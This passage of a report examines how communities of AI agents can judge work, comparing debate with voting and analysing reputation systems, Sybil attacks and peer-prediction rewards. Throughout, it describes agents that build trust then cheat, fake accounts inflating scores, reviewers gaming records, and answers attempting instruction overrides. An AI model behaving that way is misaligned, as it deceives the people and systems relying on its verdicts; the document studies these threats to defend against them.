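| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone sees all answers, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone sees all answers, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Everyone sees a few answers, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Everyone sees a few answers, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| A central agent merges the answers, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
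| A central agent merges the answers, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

The simple vote had the best average for both models. With Qwen, most of its lead over the best debate came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six sets, both scored about 73%. With Llama, the vote stayed about 2.5 points ahead even without arithmetic. Choi and colleagues also tried a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, on two sets, and there the vote and the better debates did about equally well. Debate did better on medical questions when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist (84.2% against 82.4%).

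#### Why debate might not help on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a theorem. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent it saw give that answer. If the weights add up to *S*, and the agent sees *n* answers of which *c* are right, its probability of answering correctly changes from *p* to

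$$p'=\frac{S\,p+c}{S+n}$$

If the agents it sees are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of *c* is *np* and the expected value of *p*′ is *p*. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a *martingale*.

Suppose an agent has a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so it is right 70% of the time. It then sees five answers, including its own. Its chance of being right next time rises to 12/15, or 80%, if all five are right, and falls to 9/15, or 60%, if only two are. Averaged over every set of answers it might see, its chance of being right stays at 70%.

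The theorem concerns individual agents, but the group's accuracy can still fall. If five agents judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority before the debate is right 83.7% of the time. If debate then brings all five to the same answer without making any of them more accurate, the group is right only 70% of the time, because the vote no longer combines independent judgments.

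The theorem depends on the assumption that agents count answers and never check arguments. In this model a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one, so a reviewer can't win the others over with a decisive counterexample. Choi and colleagues extend the result to agents of unequal ability, but not to agents who can recognise a good argument. The theorem therefore shows that discussion is useless when agents only exchange opinions. Whether language models do more than that is an empirical question, and in these experiments the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round.

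Choi and colleagues then changed the debate so that an agent kept its answer once it was right. After five rounds in which every agent saw all the answers, average accuracy on Qwen was 82.9%, well above that of a simple vote. This required knowing the right answers, but a community with a proof checker could do the same for proofs that pass. The researchers also tried two versions that need no answer key. In one, agents kept their answer if it matched the majority's, and in the other, they sometimes switched to the majority's answer. Both versions reached about 76% after two rounds, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than the simple vote.

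### Voting or talking until everyone agrees

Some communities may prefer to discuss work until enough reviewers agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Three agents with different expert roles took turns speaking. Under the three consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate stopped when more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed. Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted by single choice, ranking, points or approval.

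The table compares the average score for each family of rules, leaving out approval voting, with that of one agent reasoning step by step.

| Task | One agent, 8B | Vote, 8B | Consensus, 8B | One agent, 70B | Vote, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
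| GPQA (expert science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (several steps) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks, where it beat voting by 2.8 points with the 8-billion-parameter model, and voting for reasoning tasks, where it beat consensus by 13.2 points. The 13.2-point figure is shaky because two-thirds of it comes from the murder mysteries, where the small model often failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules. The 70-billion-parameter model followed the prompt, and consensus then did slightly better than voting on that task. Voting still did better on reasoning tasks overall with the larger model, but almost entirely because of the reading test. With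 the larger model, a debate of either kind beat a single agent on average in only two of the six tasks.

Consensus did better than voting on reading-comprehension questions that the text didn't answer, and stricter consensus did better still. This could matter to a community that wants reviewers to admit when the evidence doesn't settle a claim.

Approval voting handles nearly identical options well, but here the agents were unexpectedly so agreeable that they often approved everything. On MMLU, 59% of debates using approval voting were still undecided at the five-round limit.

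The agents also became less critical when they could read what others had said. When asked whether they wanted to challenge the answer a debate had reached, they did so 10% less often overall if they saw the discussion, and 60% less often on StrategyQA. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall as the agents talked for more rounds before voting, apart from a jump at the tenth round. It rose slightly as more agents took part. With a fixed budget, a community should probably add reviewers before it lengthens discussions.

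### Debating whether to accept or reject

In those experiments, agents had to find an answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) studied a task closer to review, in which 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judged whether another model's answer was correct. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts in each setting, on questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning.

Phi-4, the best single judge, was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten possible juries of three drawn from the five best judges, the most accurate was Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which was right 89.61% of the time. The improvement of 0.06 percentage points is about 39 verdicts out of 64,824 and is smaller than the standard error of about 0.12 points. Seven of the ten juries did worse than Phi-4 alone. The best judges made mostly the same mistakes, so a majority vote rarely corrected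 them.

In each debate, three agents first judged the answer separately. If they disagreed, they went through up to five rounds in which each reviewed its own reasoning, criticised the others' and gave a new verdict. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. Some debates used three different models, and others used three copies of one model with different amounts of randomness.

| Debaters | Strongest member alone | After debate |
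|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 87.61% | 86.92% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.81% | 87.04% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-0.6B | 76.37% | 75.59% |
| Three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.91% | 78.01% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.96% | 83.89% |
| Three copies of LLaMA-3.2-1B | 65.53% | 62.96% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 87.81% | 84.52% |

Every debate did worse than its strongest member. When the three copies of Qwen3-4B initially disagreed, an agent with the right verdict gave it up in 35–40% of cases after reading the others' arguments. When all three initially agreed, the debate ended immediately, so the agents never discussed mistakes they all shared.

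The mixed debates are weaker evidence against discussion than they look. Both were more accurate than their average member, and Laddha and colleagues don't report how accurate a plain vote among the same three models would have been. Some of the loss may come from including weak judges rather than from discussion. The judges were also given the correct answer, so they had little to argue about. Reviewers of a new proof have no answer key, so a colleague's objection could tell them much more.

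Even without a debate, an argument can mislead a reviewer. When Qwen2.5-3B was allowed to reason before judging answers to altered school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.5%. Its mistakes were concentrated on answers with partly correct reasoning and a wrong result, where it followed the steps given to the same wrong result. But on questions about what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

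### Looking only at the point of disagreement

A dispute about a long proof is often about a single step. AgentAuditor, the method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, finds that step and uses a separate model to judge it.

Software first cuts each agent's reasoning into short steps and arranges them in a tree. Steps that mean nearly the same thing share a branch, and the tree splits where the reasoning differs. At each split, the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each side. It checks their facts, logic and assumptions, then chooses a branch and moves to the next split. It can keep a second branch open in case an early choice was wrong.

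In one example, most of the agents reached the same wrong answer to a word problem about pizzas. The auditor rejected a branch that mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes, and another that counted a person the problem hadn't mentioned. A vote would have counted the agents' answers without checking for either mistake.

Across four ways of organizing the agents and four sets of questions, AgentAuditor was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote. When the majority is wrong but at least one agent is right, a majority vote always fails. On school mathematics problems, AgentAuditor got 65.4% of these cases right, compared with 6.7% for a model that judged the complete answers. It also kept the right answer in 97.3% of the cases where the majority had it. At those rates, auditing gets more answers right than voting if the minority is right more than about once for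 every 24 times that the majority is.

It also used fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than the alternatives that used a model to decide, with 973 per question compared with 1,762 for judging complete answers. However, the researchers also trained the auditor on examples in which the amount of support for a branch didn't indicate whether it was right, so some of the improvement may come from this training and not from the tree. With a stronger model, the advantage shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7 points, because a vote was already right more than 92% of the time. If every agent makes the same mistake, the tree has no split for the auditor to examine.

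### Keeping the benefit of discussion

Having reviewers write their verdicts before any discussion keeps the first speaker from steering everyone else. When Kaesberg and colleagues made all three language model agents write an answer before any of them spoke, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points. It rose by 7.4 points when the agents also couldn't exchange messages and saw only the solutions from the previous round. The agents in Choi and colleagues' debates also began alone, but they lost much of the benefit by revising their answers. A community should therefore keep the first verdicts on record even when reviewers later change them.

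**Commit-reveal** keeps reviewers' verdicts independent even if they try to look at one another's votes. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. It is not feasible in practice to recover the text from the string or to find a second text that gives the same string.

1. Each reviewer writes down its verdict and its reasons, adds a long random number and publishes the hash of the whole text.
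2. After the deadline for hashes, every reviewer publishes the text and the number.
3. Software hashes each text again and throws out any vote that doesn't match.

Without the random number, anyone could hash "accept" and "reject" and see which result matches a reviewer's commitment. A reviewer can still watch the others reveal their votes and then withhold its own, so the community needs to penalize withholding. The procedure also doesn't stop reviewers from agreeing on their votes in private beforehand. If everyone trusts the community's server, it can hold the votes until the deadline instead. Johnson's protocol includes commit-reveal, but he has tested the effect of removing it only in simulation.

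**Assigned critics** are told to look for flaws. The evidence from language models is discouraging, though none of it tests a single critic on a panel of ordinary reviewers. Kaesberg and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they told all the agents to be critical. In Laddha and colleagues' study, telling Phi-4-mini to be a highly critical reviewer lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length, because it began to reject correct answers. Qwen3-14B's accuracy hardly changed. Agents can spot errors, since those in *Voting or Consensus?* challenged 75% of the wrong answers that the researchers planted. But when they challenged answers that the debates had produced, the answers they proposed instead were no better on the whole. A critic's objection should therefore lead to a check, not count as a rejection. A critic is probably most useful on a panel that agrees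 from the start, because neither a debate nor an audit of disagreements will examine that panel's shared mistakes.

**Required evidence** means that a reviewer can change the outcome only by pointing to something the others can check, such as a failing input or the line where a proof breaks. AgentAuditor is the closest test of this with language models, since its auditor rules on particular steps. Asking for reasons isn't enough. When Kaesberg and colleagues let agents share their reasoning but not their answers, accuracy fell by 6.4 points and the final answers became more alike.

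A community could combine these designs by collecting sealed verdicts with reasons, revealing them together, and limiting discussion to the points where reviewers disagree. Reviewers could then change their votes only by citing evidence that somebody else had checked. If nobody cited such evidence, the first count would stand. None of these studies tested the whole sequence with language models. A fair test would compare it with a plain vote among the same reviewers.

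## Should agents with better track records have more votes?

In most experiments so far, every reviewer's vote counted equally. Weighting each vote by the log-odds that the reviewer is right would do better, but only if the community knew those odds. It has to estimate them from past verdicts, and an agent that understands the method can try to fake a good record.

### Turning a record into a score

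Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed the *Beta reputation system* in 2002. It keeps two numbers for each agent, α (alpha) for good outcomes and β (beta) for bad ones. Both start at 1, and the score is

$$r=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

A new agent therefore scores 0.5. If the community later upholds eight of its verdicts and overturns two, α rises to 9 and β to 3, and the score is 9/12, or 0.75. This is slightly below the raw success rate of 80% because the starting values act like one extra success and one extra failure. They matter less as the record grows, so 80 upheld verdicts and 20 overturned ones give 0.79. They also keep a short perfect record from getting unlimited weight, since 20 upheld verdicts out of 20 give 0.95.

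Old verdicts should count for less, because agents change. Jøsang and Ismail discount a verdict each time a newer one arrives, so an agent that stops reviewing keeps its score. Johnson's protocol shrinks α and β as time passes. At his simulation's rate of 1% a round, both halve in about 69 rounds, so an α of 9 and a β of 3 become 4.5 and 1.5. The score is still 0.75, but one overturned verdict would now lower it to 0.64, compared with 0.69 before α and β shrank.

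As written, that formula lets an agent escape a bad record by staying silent. It shrinks the two starting values as well as the record, so after a long silence the next verdict almost entirely determines the score. An agent with no upheld verdicts and ten overturned ones scores 0.08. If it stays silent for 500 rounds and then gets one verdict right, its score is 0.93.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a system that avoids this. Agents use it to rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have dealt with. Cairn shrinks only the evidence above the starting values, with a half-life of three days. After three days, the 9 and 3 become 5 and 2, for a score of 0.71, and after a month the score is back at 0.50.

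Cairn also reports its confidence in each score as *n*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the number of ratings left after decay, and moves the published score towards 0.5 when confidence is low. An agent with no ratings and an agent with five good and five bad ones both score 0.5, but their confidence is 0 and 0.77. A half-life of three days makes sense for an online service that may break overnight, but it is much too short for reviewers if it takes weeks to find out whether a verdict was right.

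A community also has to decide how to convert scores into voting weight. Johnson's protocol bases the weight on the score itself, so a reviewer who guesses at random still gets more than half the weight of one who is right 90% of the time. If votes were weighted by the log-odds of a reviewer being right, the random guesser would get no weight.

### What counts as being right?

A community can score each reviewer on whether its verdicts matched the facts. A proof checker may later reject a proof that reviewers accepted, or a rerun may fail to reproduce a result. The community can also slip in test items whose validity it already knows.

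The community can instead treat its own decision as correct and reward the reviewers who voted with it. Every vote then produces immediate feedback, and Johnson's protocol relies on this method for most updates. But the method measures how often reviewers agree with the community, so it can penalize reviewers who are right when the community is wrong.

Suppose five reviewers start with scores of 0.5 and judge ten contributions, and three of them make the same mistake on all ten. The three win every vote, so each ends with an α of 11 and a β of 1, for a score of 0.92, while the two correct dissenters fall to 0.08. If five new reviewers with scores of 0.5 join and side with the dissenters on a similar contribution, the three still win, because their weights total 2.75 and the other seven's total 2.67. Log-odds weights would be worse, because the dissenters' weights would be negative and their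 correct votes would count for the wrong side.

The dissenters may also struggle to get the mistake corrected. In Johnson's protocol, only agents with high scores may dispute accepted work, so the two agents who know what is wrong can't dispute it themselves. If an agent with a high enough score does so, a new panel hears the case, but this helps only if the panel's members don't share the mistake. Johnson acknowledges that his argument for the scores is circular, because it assumes that honest reviewers already have most of the weight. His simulation includes wrong feedback, but it reverses 15% of outcomes at random, so the errors don't consistently favour one side.

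Even when a community waits for proof, a reviewer could keep a spotless record by rejecting everything. Other agents use accepted work and may discover its flaws, but they have little reason to look again at rejected work. To prevent this, the community has to check a random sample of both accepted and rejected work. A reviewer can also build a good record by choosing easy cases, so test items should cover a range of difficulty and look like ordinary submissions.

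### Trust passed from agent to agent

The Beta score gives every rating the same weight, whoever gave it. *EigenTrust*, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, gives more weight to ratings from agents that others trust. Each agent's score therefore depends on other agents' scores, but the calculation still reaches an answer.

1. Each agent subtracts its bad experiences with every other agent from its good ones. Suppose A has +3 for B and +1 for C, B has +2 for both A and C, and C has +4 for B and −1 for A.
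2. Software replaces negative numbers with zero and divides each agent's ratings by their total, so that every agent has one unit of trust to give.
3. Administrators choose one or more *seeds*, agents they trust in advance. Here the only seed is A, which starts with all the trust.
4. In each round, every agent passes on 80% of its trust in the proportions it has chosen, and the other 20% goes back to the seed. The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing.

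| Trust given by | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If *C* is this table, *t* the list of trust values, *p* the seeds' shares and ε (epsilon) the part that returns to them, each round computes

$$t_{\text{new}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,C^{\mathsf T}t+\varepsilon p$$

A is the seed and starts with a trust of 1, while B and C start with 0. After one round, A, B and C have 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. After two rounds they have 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28, and they eventually settle at 0.36, 0.40 and 0.23. B ends up with more trust than A because A and C both favour B.

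Johnson takes a weighted average of an agent's Beta score and its EigenTrust value, but EigenTrust values always add up to 1, so most are small in a large community. In a community of 100 agents, the average is 0.01. Suppose two agents both have Beta scores of 0.75, but one has the average trust value and the other has ten times as much. An equal blend gives them weights of 0.38 and 0.425. The protocol would have to rescale the trust values before they could make much difference.

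### One operator with many accounts

John Douceur's 2002 paper gave the Sybil attack its name. He showed that, under realistic assumptions, a network can't rule the attack out without a central authority that vouches for identities. The network could require each account to pass a test, such as a long computation, but an operator with more computers can pass it for more accounts. If the accounts aren't all tested at the same time, a single computer can pass the test for many of them.

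In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman called a reputation formula *Sybilproof* if no agent can improve its standing by creating extra accounts and inventing ratings among them. They proved that no useful formula has this property if it treats all agents alike. Such a formula uses only the pattern of ratings. An operator can therefore copy the entire community with fake accounts, including the ratings between them, and the formula has to give the copy of the top agent the same score as the original.

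The impossibility result doesn't apply to EigenTrust with seeds, because seeds make the formula treat some agents differently. The result shows that a Sybilproof formula must do this, but not that doing so is enough to make a formula Sybilproof. It therefore doesn't support the common claim that seeds make EigenTrust Sybilproof, which Johnson uses to argue for a limit on Sybil influence.

The three-agent example shows that EigenTrust isn't. Suppose C creates one fake account and gives all its trust to the account, which gives all its trust back to C. A and B don't change their ratings.

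| | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| C's fake account | – | 0.26 |

C moves from last place to first, and with its fake account it controls 58% of the trust. Trust that reaches C now passes back and forth between the two accounts, except for the 20% that returns to the seed each round. C couldn't have done this honestly, since no split of its trust between A and B would have given it more than 0.23.

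Seeds still limit how much trust fake accounts can gain. A group of fake accounts can hold at most (1 − ε)/ε times the trust that outsiders offer it, which is four times in this example. C reaches that limit with one fake account, so adding a thousand more would not increase the total. A group that no outsider trusts gets nothing. Without seeds, the 20% would be split equally among all accounts, so a closed group with 97% of the accounts would end up with 97% of the trust, even if nobody else trusted it.

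Johnson's version lacks part of this protection. If an agent has rated no one positively, his formula spreads its trust evenly over all accounts, so an operator can collect more of that trust by registering more accounts. Kamvar and colleagues' formula sends it to the seeds instead.

Cheng and Friedman also found formulas that do resist fake accounts. One treats trust like water in pipes and scores an agent by the most that could flow to it from a chosen starting agent. In the example, 0.25 can flow from A to C directly and 0.5 through B, so C scores 0.75. C can't raise this score with fake accounts, because all the trust it receives has to come through A's and B's ratings. C can lower B's score from 1 to 0.75 by withdrawing its trust in B, but it doesn't need a fake account to do that.

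### Newcomers

A common defence is to give new accounts very little weight, but enough of them can still outvote established reviewers. If five established reviewers each have a weight of 0.8 and each new account has 0.05, then 81 new accounts outvote the five by 4.05 to 4. Johnson acknowledges this weakness. His limit on Sybil influence applies to each account, and an operator can create thousands.

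His protocol also bars the newest accounts from reviewing, so an attacker has to wait. During that time, the attacker can submit sound, uncontroversial work from each account to raise its score. Once each account has a weight of 0.5, nine can outvote the five.

If new reviewers start with too high a score, a reviewer can escape a bad record by registering again. One who has fallen to 0.08, for example, can return to 0.5. If new reviewers start too low, good ones have no influence for a long time. Test items can shorten the wait, since an agent that gets 18 of 20 right starts with a Beta score of 0.86. But such a test measures only accuracy, so 81 copies of a strong model would all pass it even though their judgments aren't independent.

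The community can instead limit the combined weight of accounts that belong together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, present a system that does this for agents running on the same model. If *m* such agents have equal weights *w*, the group gets no more than

$$w\left[1+0.15\left(\sqrt{m}-1\right)\right]$$

Three copies together have 1.11 times the weight of one. The 81 accounts would have 2.2 times the weight of one, or 0.11 in total, and would lose badly to the five reviewers. This works only if the community knows which accounts share a model, and an attacker would try to hide that. An honest specialist might also lose some weight because many other agents use the same popular model.

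### Agents that earn trust and then exploit it

An agent can behave well until it has a lot of influence and then cheat. A plain Beta score responds slowly when this happens. After 100 upheld verdicts, an agent scores 0.99, and the community would have to overturn its next 100 verdicts before the score fell to 0.5. MiniRep and Cairn, both from September 2026, are designed to react faster.

#### MiniRep

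MiniRep combines several agents' answers to the same question. Past performance counts, but so does the answer each agent has just given.

1. A small language model estimates whether each answer is correct. Software also measures how far the answers agree, counting copies of one model as a single source, and looks for signs of manipulation, such as an attempt to override instructions.
2. MiniRep raises or lowers each agent's historical weight according to its current answer. If the answer's quality is 0.3 below the median on a scale from 0 to 1, for example, the agent keeps about 41% of its weight. An answer that looks like an attack loses almost all of it.
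3. MiniRep applies the limit on agents that share a model, chooses a smaller panel and combines its answers.
4. It then updates the records for the next task. An agent that submitted a suspicious answer has much less influence for at least three tasks.

An agent's record of recent quality falls quickly and recovers slowly. A single answer rated 0.1 lowers a record of 0.9 to 0.66, and the agent then needs 19 answers rated 0.9 to get back to 0.85.

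Zhang and colleagues tested the system with ten agents, up to three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three areas. They simulated seven attacks. In some, the attackers all gave the same wrong answer or argued for one wrong conclusion in different ways. In others, the attackers changed one arithmetic operation or boundary value in a sound answer, or behaved honestly for 30 tasks before attacking. Combining the attacks with different mixes of models and choices of attacker gave 112 conditions in each area.

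| Average score under attack | Equal votes | Beta | EigenTrust | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 43.8% | 54.4% | 42.0% | 62.0% |
| Programming | 51.8% | 73.9% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 10.7% | 19.6% | 12.4% | 21.2% |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 27.9% | 34.9% | 28.5% | 33.9% |

On programming tasks, the attackers were particularly successful when all agents had equal votes. The method for combining programs favours code with the same structure, but honest agents often write different programs that all work. Three attackers who submit the same faulty program can therefore look like the largest group.

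The EigenTrust column is weak evidence of how EigenTrust would perform with seeds. The agents in this experiment didn't rate one another, so Zhang and colleagues gave every agent the same ratings and used no seeds.

Some attackers first earned a good reputation. In one mix of models on the programming tasks, they behaved well for 30 tasks and then attacked on every task. With equal votes, the agents got 45–48% of the programs right, compared with 75–80% with Beta and 81–82% with MiniRep. When only some of the attackers attacked at a time, MiniRep beat the best alternative in one of four cases, tied in two and lost in one. So MiniRep helped against these attackers, but a simple Beta score provided most of the protection.

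It is hard to tell how much of MiniRep's advantage comes from reputation. In mathematics, it beat the best alternative by 7.6 points under attack and by 7.5 points without an attack. This suggests that much of the lead comes from inspecting the current answers, which the other methods did not do. All the methods with a memory also received an estimate of every answer's quality right after each task, which few communities could count on.

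The experiment had other limits. The system knew which agents shared a model, the agents didn't debate, and the small models that screen answers had been trained on five of the seven attacks. Zhang and colleagues didn't test attackers who know how the screening models work. The scores also depend partly on agreement, so MiniRep could still reward a mistake that several different models share.

#### Cairn

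Chard and colleagues simulated agents that use one another's services and then submit ratings. Some always gave wrong answers, some were right only part of the time, and some gave every other agent the lowest rating. Others formed groups that praised their own members, and still others worked well at first and then failed. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

With honest raters, the scores of unreliable agents came within 0.017 of their true success rates on average. The system detected 95% of the agents that turned bad within the simulated period, and the rest when the simulation ran longer. But once an agent had a low score, others used it less and gave it fewer ratings, so its score drifted back towards 0.5. They then started to use it again, had more bad experiences and lowered its score once more. A patient attacker could exploit this cycle.

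Refusing to use low-rated agents made liars harder to identify. When agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified the liars perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. When agents used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and enough evidence behind it, F1 fell to 0.07, because nobody collected new evidence about the liars. The filter may still have protected agents from liars, since F1 measures only whether the scores identified them. Similarly, a community of reviewers that completely ignores agents with low scores never finds out whether they have improved or whether the scores were wrong, so it should keep giving them test items.

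Cairn also needs honest raters to outnumber dishonest ones. In the simulation, agents that slandered everyone else did little damage until they approached half of the raters, at which point nearly all the honest agents got bad scores. One operator with enough accounts could produce that result, and the simulation didn't include an attacker who keeps creating new accounts.

Chard and colleagues also tried the ratings on Moltbook. An AI judge rated three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. Its ratings had almost no correlation with karma (0.02), and the agents it rated best and worst had nearly the same median karma, 116 and 117. A second AI judge rated 3,306 of the comments and mostly agreed with the first, with a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that karma and the judges' ratings measure different things. Both judges could still be wrong, because two models can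 share a bias and no human checked their ratings. Even so, a community that used karma as a voting weight would probably reward popularity.

### Reputation on a public registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on blockchains, public ledgers that no single company controls. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it, the reputation registry stores feedback, and the validation registry is meant to store independent checks of agents' work.

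For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the identity and feedback records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry operating on any of the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
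| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged groups of reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove a common owner, since an exchange or platform may fund many unrelated users' accounts. But the largest groups also gave long lists of agents similar scores and the same labels, which looks more like automated rating than independent judgment.

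The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Reviewers also don't have to show that they ever used the agent. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made the kind of payment that agents there use to buy services.

Some reviewers score agents out of 5, others score them out of 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars in the same field. The registry can return a plain average of these numbers, and a single extreme value can shift that average by any amount. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. For agents registered on more than one blockchain, scores on one chain did not correlate significantly with scores on another.

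The standard warns about Sybils and doesn't present the raw average as a measure of trust. Users are meant to choose which reviewers to count, or to rely on other services that do so. Xiong and colleagues say those services mostly don't exist yet. They recommend fixed scales, evidence of a real interaction, limits on the influence of accounts with a common funder, and a median or trimmed average. A median would keep a single extreme rating from distorting the score, but an operator who controls more than half of the ratings could still determine the median. A community that wants to use these records as voting weights would have to do most of this work itself. It would then have no usable feedback for most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base.

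### When the model behind an account changes

An operator can replace an agent's model and keep the same account. The model's provider may also update it without the operator noticing. The agent's score is then based on reviews by a model it no longer uses.

A long record can hide a drop in an agent's accuracy. Suppose an agent has given 1,000 verdicts, 900 of them right, and then switches to a model that is right only 60% of the time. After another 200 verdicts, its Beta score is still 0.85. Reducing the weight of old verdicts faster would help, but good reviewers would also lose credit for their past work sooner.

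An agent's identity on an ERC-8004 registry is a token that its owner can sell, and the owner can also edit the file that describes the agent. A sale clears the agent's payment address, but the feedback stays attached to the agent's ID number. Somebody can therefore buy a trusted reviewer's identity and use any model behind it.

Part of the record may still be useful after a change of model. A year of honest conduct under the same operator is some reason to expect honest conduct from the next version, though it is weak evidence of the new model's skill at checking proofs. A community could keep separate scores for the operator's conduct and the model's accuracy, and discount the accuracy record when the model changes. If each old verdict then counts as a fifth of a new one, the eight upheld and two overturned verdicts give a score of 0.65 instead of 0.75, and each new verdict changes the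 score more. Operators may not report a change of model, so the community would also have to keep giving established reviewers test items and watch for a sudden drop in accuracy.

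## Can agents be rewarded for honest verdicts when nobody knows the answer?

Test items can show whether a reviewer is accurate, but somebody has to know the answers in advance. For ordinary contributions, a community often has nothing to compare a verdict with except other reviewers' verdicts. The community could reward a reviewer whenever its verdict matches another's, a scheme economists call *output agreement*. But this encourages reviewers to guess what others will say.

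Suppose 80% of contributions are valid, and every reviewer independently judges each one correctly 70% of the time. A reviewer finds what looks like a flaw. Because most work is valid, the contribution still has a 63% chance of being valid, and a second reviewer has a 55% chance of approving it. If reviewers are rewarded for agreeing with each other, the first reviewer is therefore more likely to be rewarded if it hides the apparent flaw.

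Output agreement encourages honesty only if each reviewer expects its own verdict to be the most common one among the others. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes the Peer Truth Serum, which needs a weaker assumption and awards more points for a match on a rarer verdict. In the example, honest reviewers approve 62% of contributions and reject 38%, so a match could earn 1/0.62, or 1.61 points, on an approval and 1/0.38, or 2.63 points, on a rejection. The reviewer who found the flaw then expects 1.18 points for rejecting and 0.89 for approving. But if every reviewer rejected everything, each would earn 2.63 points every time, at least until the community updated its percentages.

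### Treating a verdict as a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed *peer prediction*, which treats each verdict as a forecast of another reviewer's verdict. In the example, a reviewer who finds no flaw should expect a second reviewer to approve with a probability of 66%. For one who finds a flaw, the figure is 55%. Software picks a second reviewer at random and scores the forecast that the first reviewer's verdict implies. One suitable formula pays

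$$100\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]$$

where *q* is the probability that the forecast gave to what the second reviewer actually said. This is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster expects the highest payment when the forecast matches its real beliefs.

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 88.5 | 56.3 |
| First reviewer rejects | 80.0 | 69.5 |

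A reviewer who found a flaw now expects 75.3 points for rejecting and 74.1 for approving, so rejecting honestly earns slightly more. The community can multiply all the rewards until the difference is worth the effort of a careful review.

Honesty is an equilibrium here, because no reviewer gains by lying if the others are honest. But approving everything without reading it is also an equilibrium, and it earns each reviewer 88.5 points, compared with an average of 76.7 for honest work. A reviewer who rejects while the others approve gets only 80.

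To calculate the forecasts, the software also needs estimates of how much work is valid and how accurate the reviewers are. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) mentions a later version in which the honest equilibrium gives a higher reward than any other, but it needs the same information.

### Comparing verdicts on several contributions

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to avoid rewarding reviewers who approve everything. Their method gives two reviewers a point if they reach the same verdict on a contribution. It then compares one reviewer's verdict on a second contribution with the other's verdict on a third, and subtracts a point if they match.

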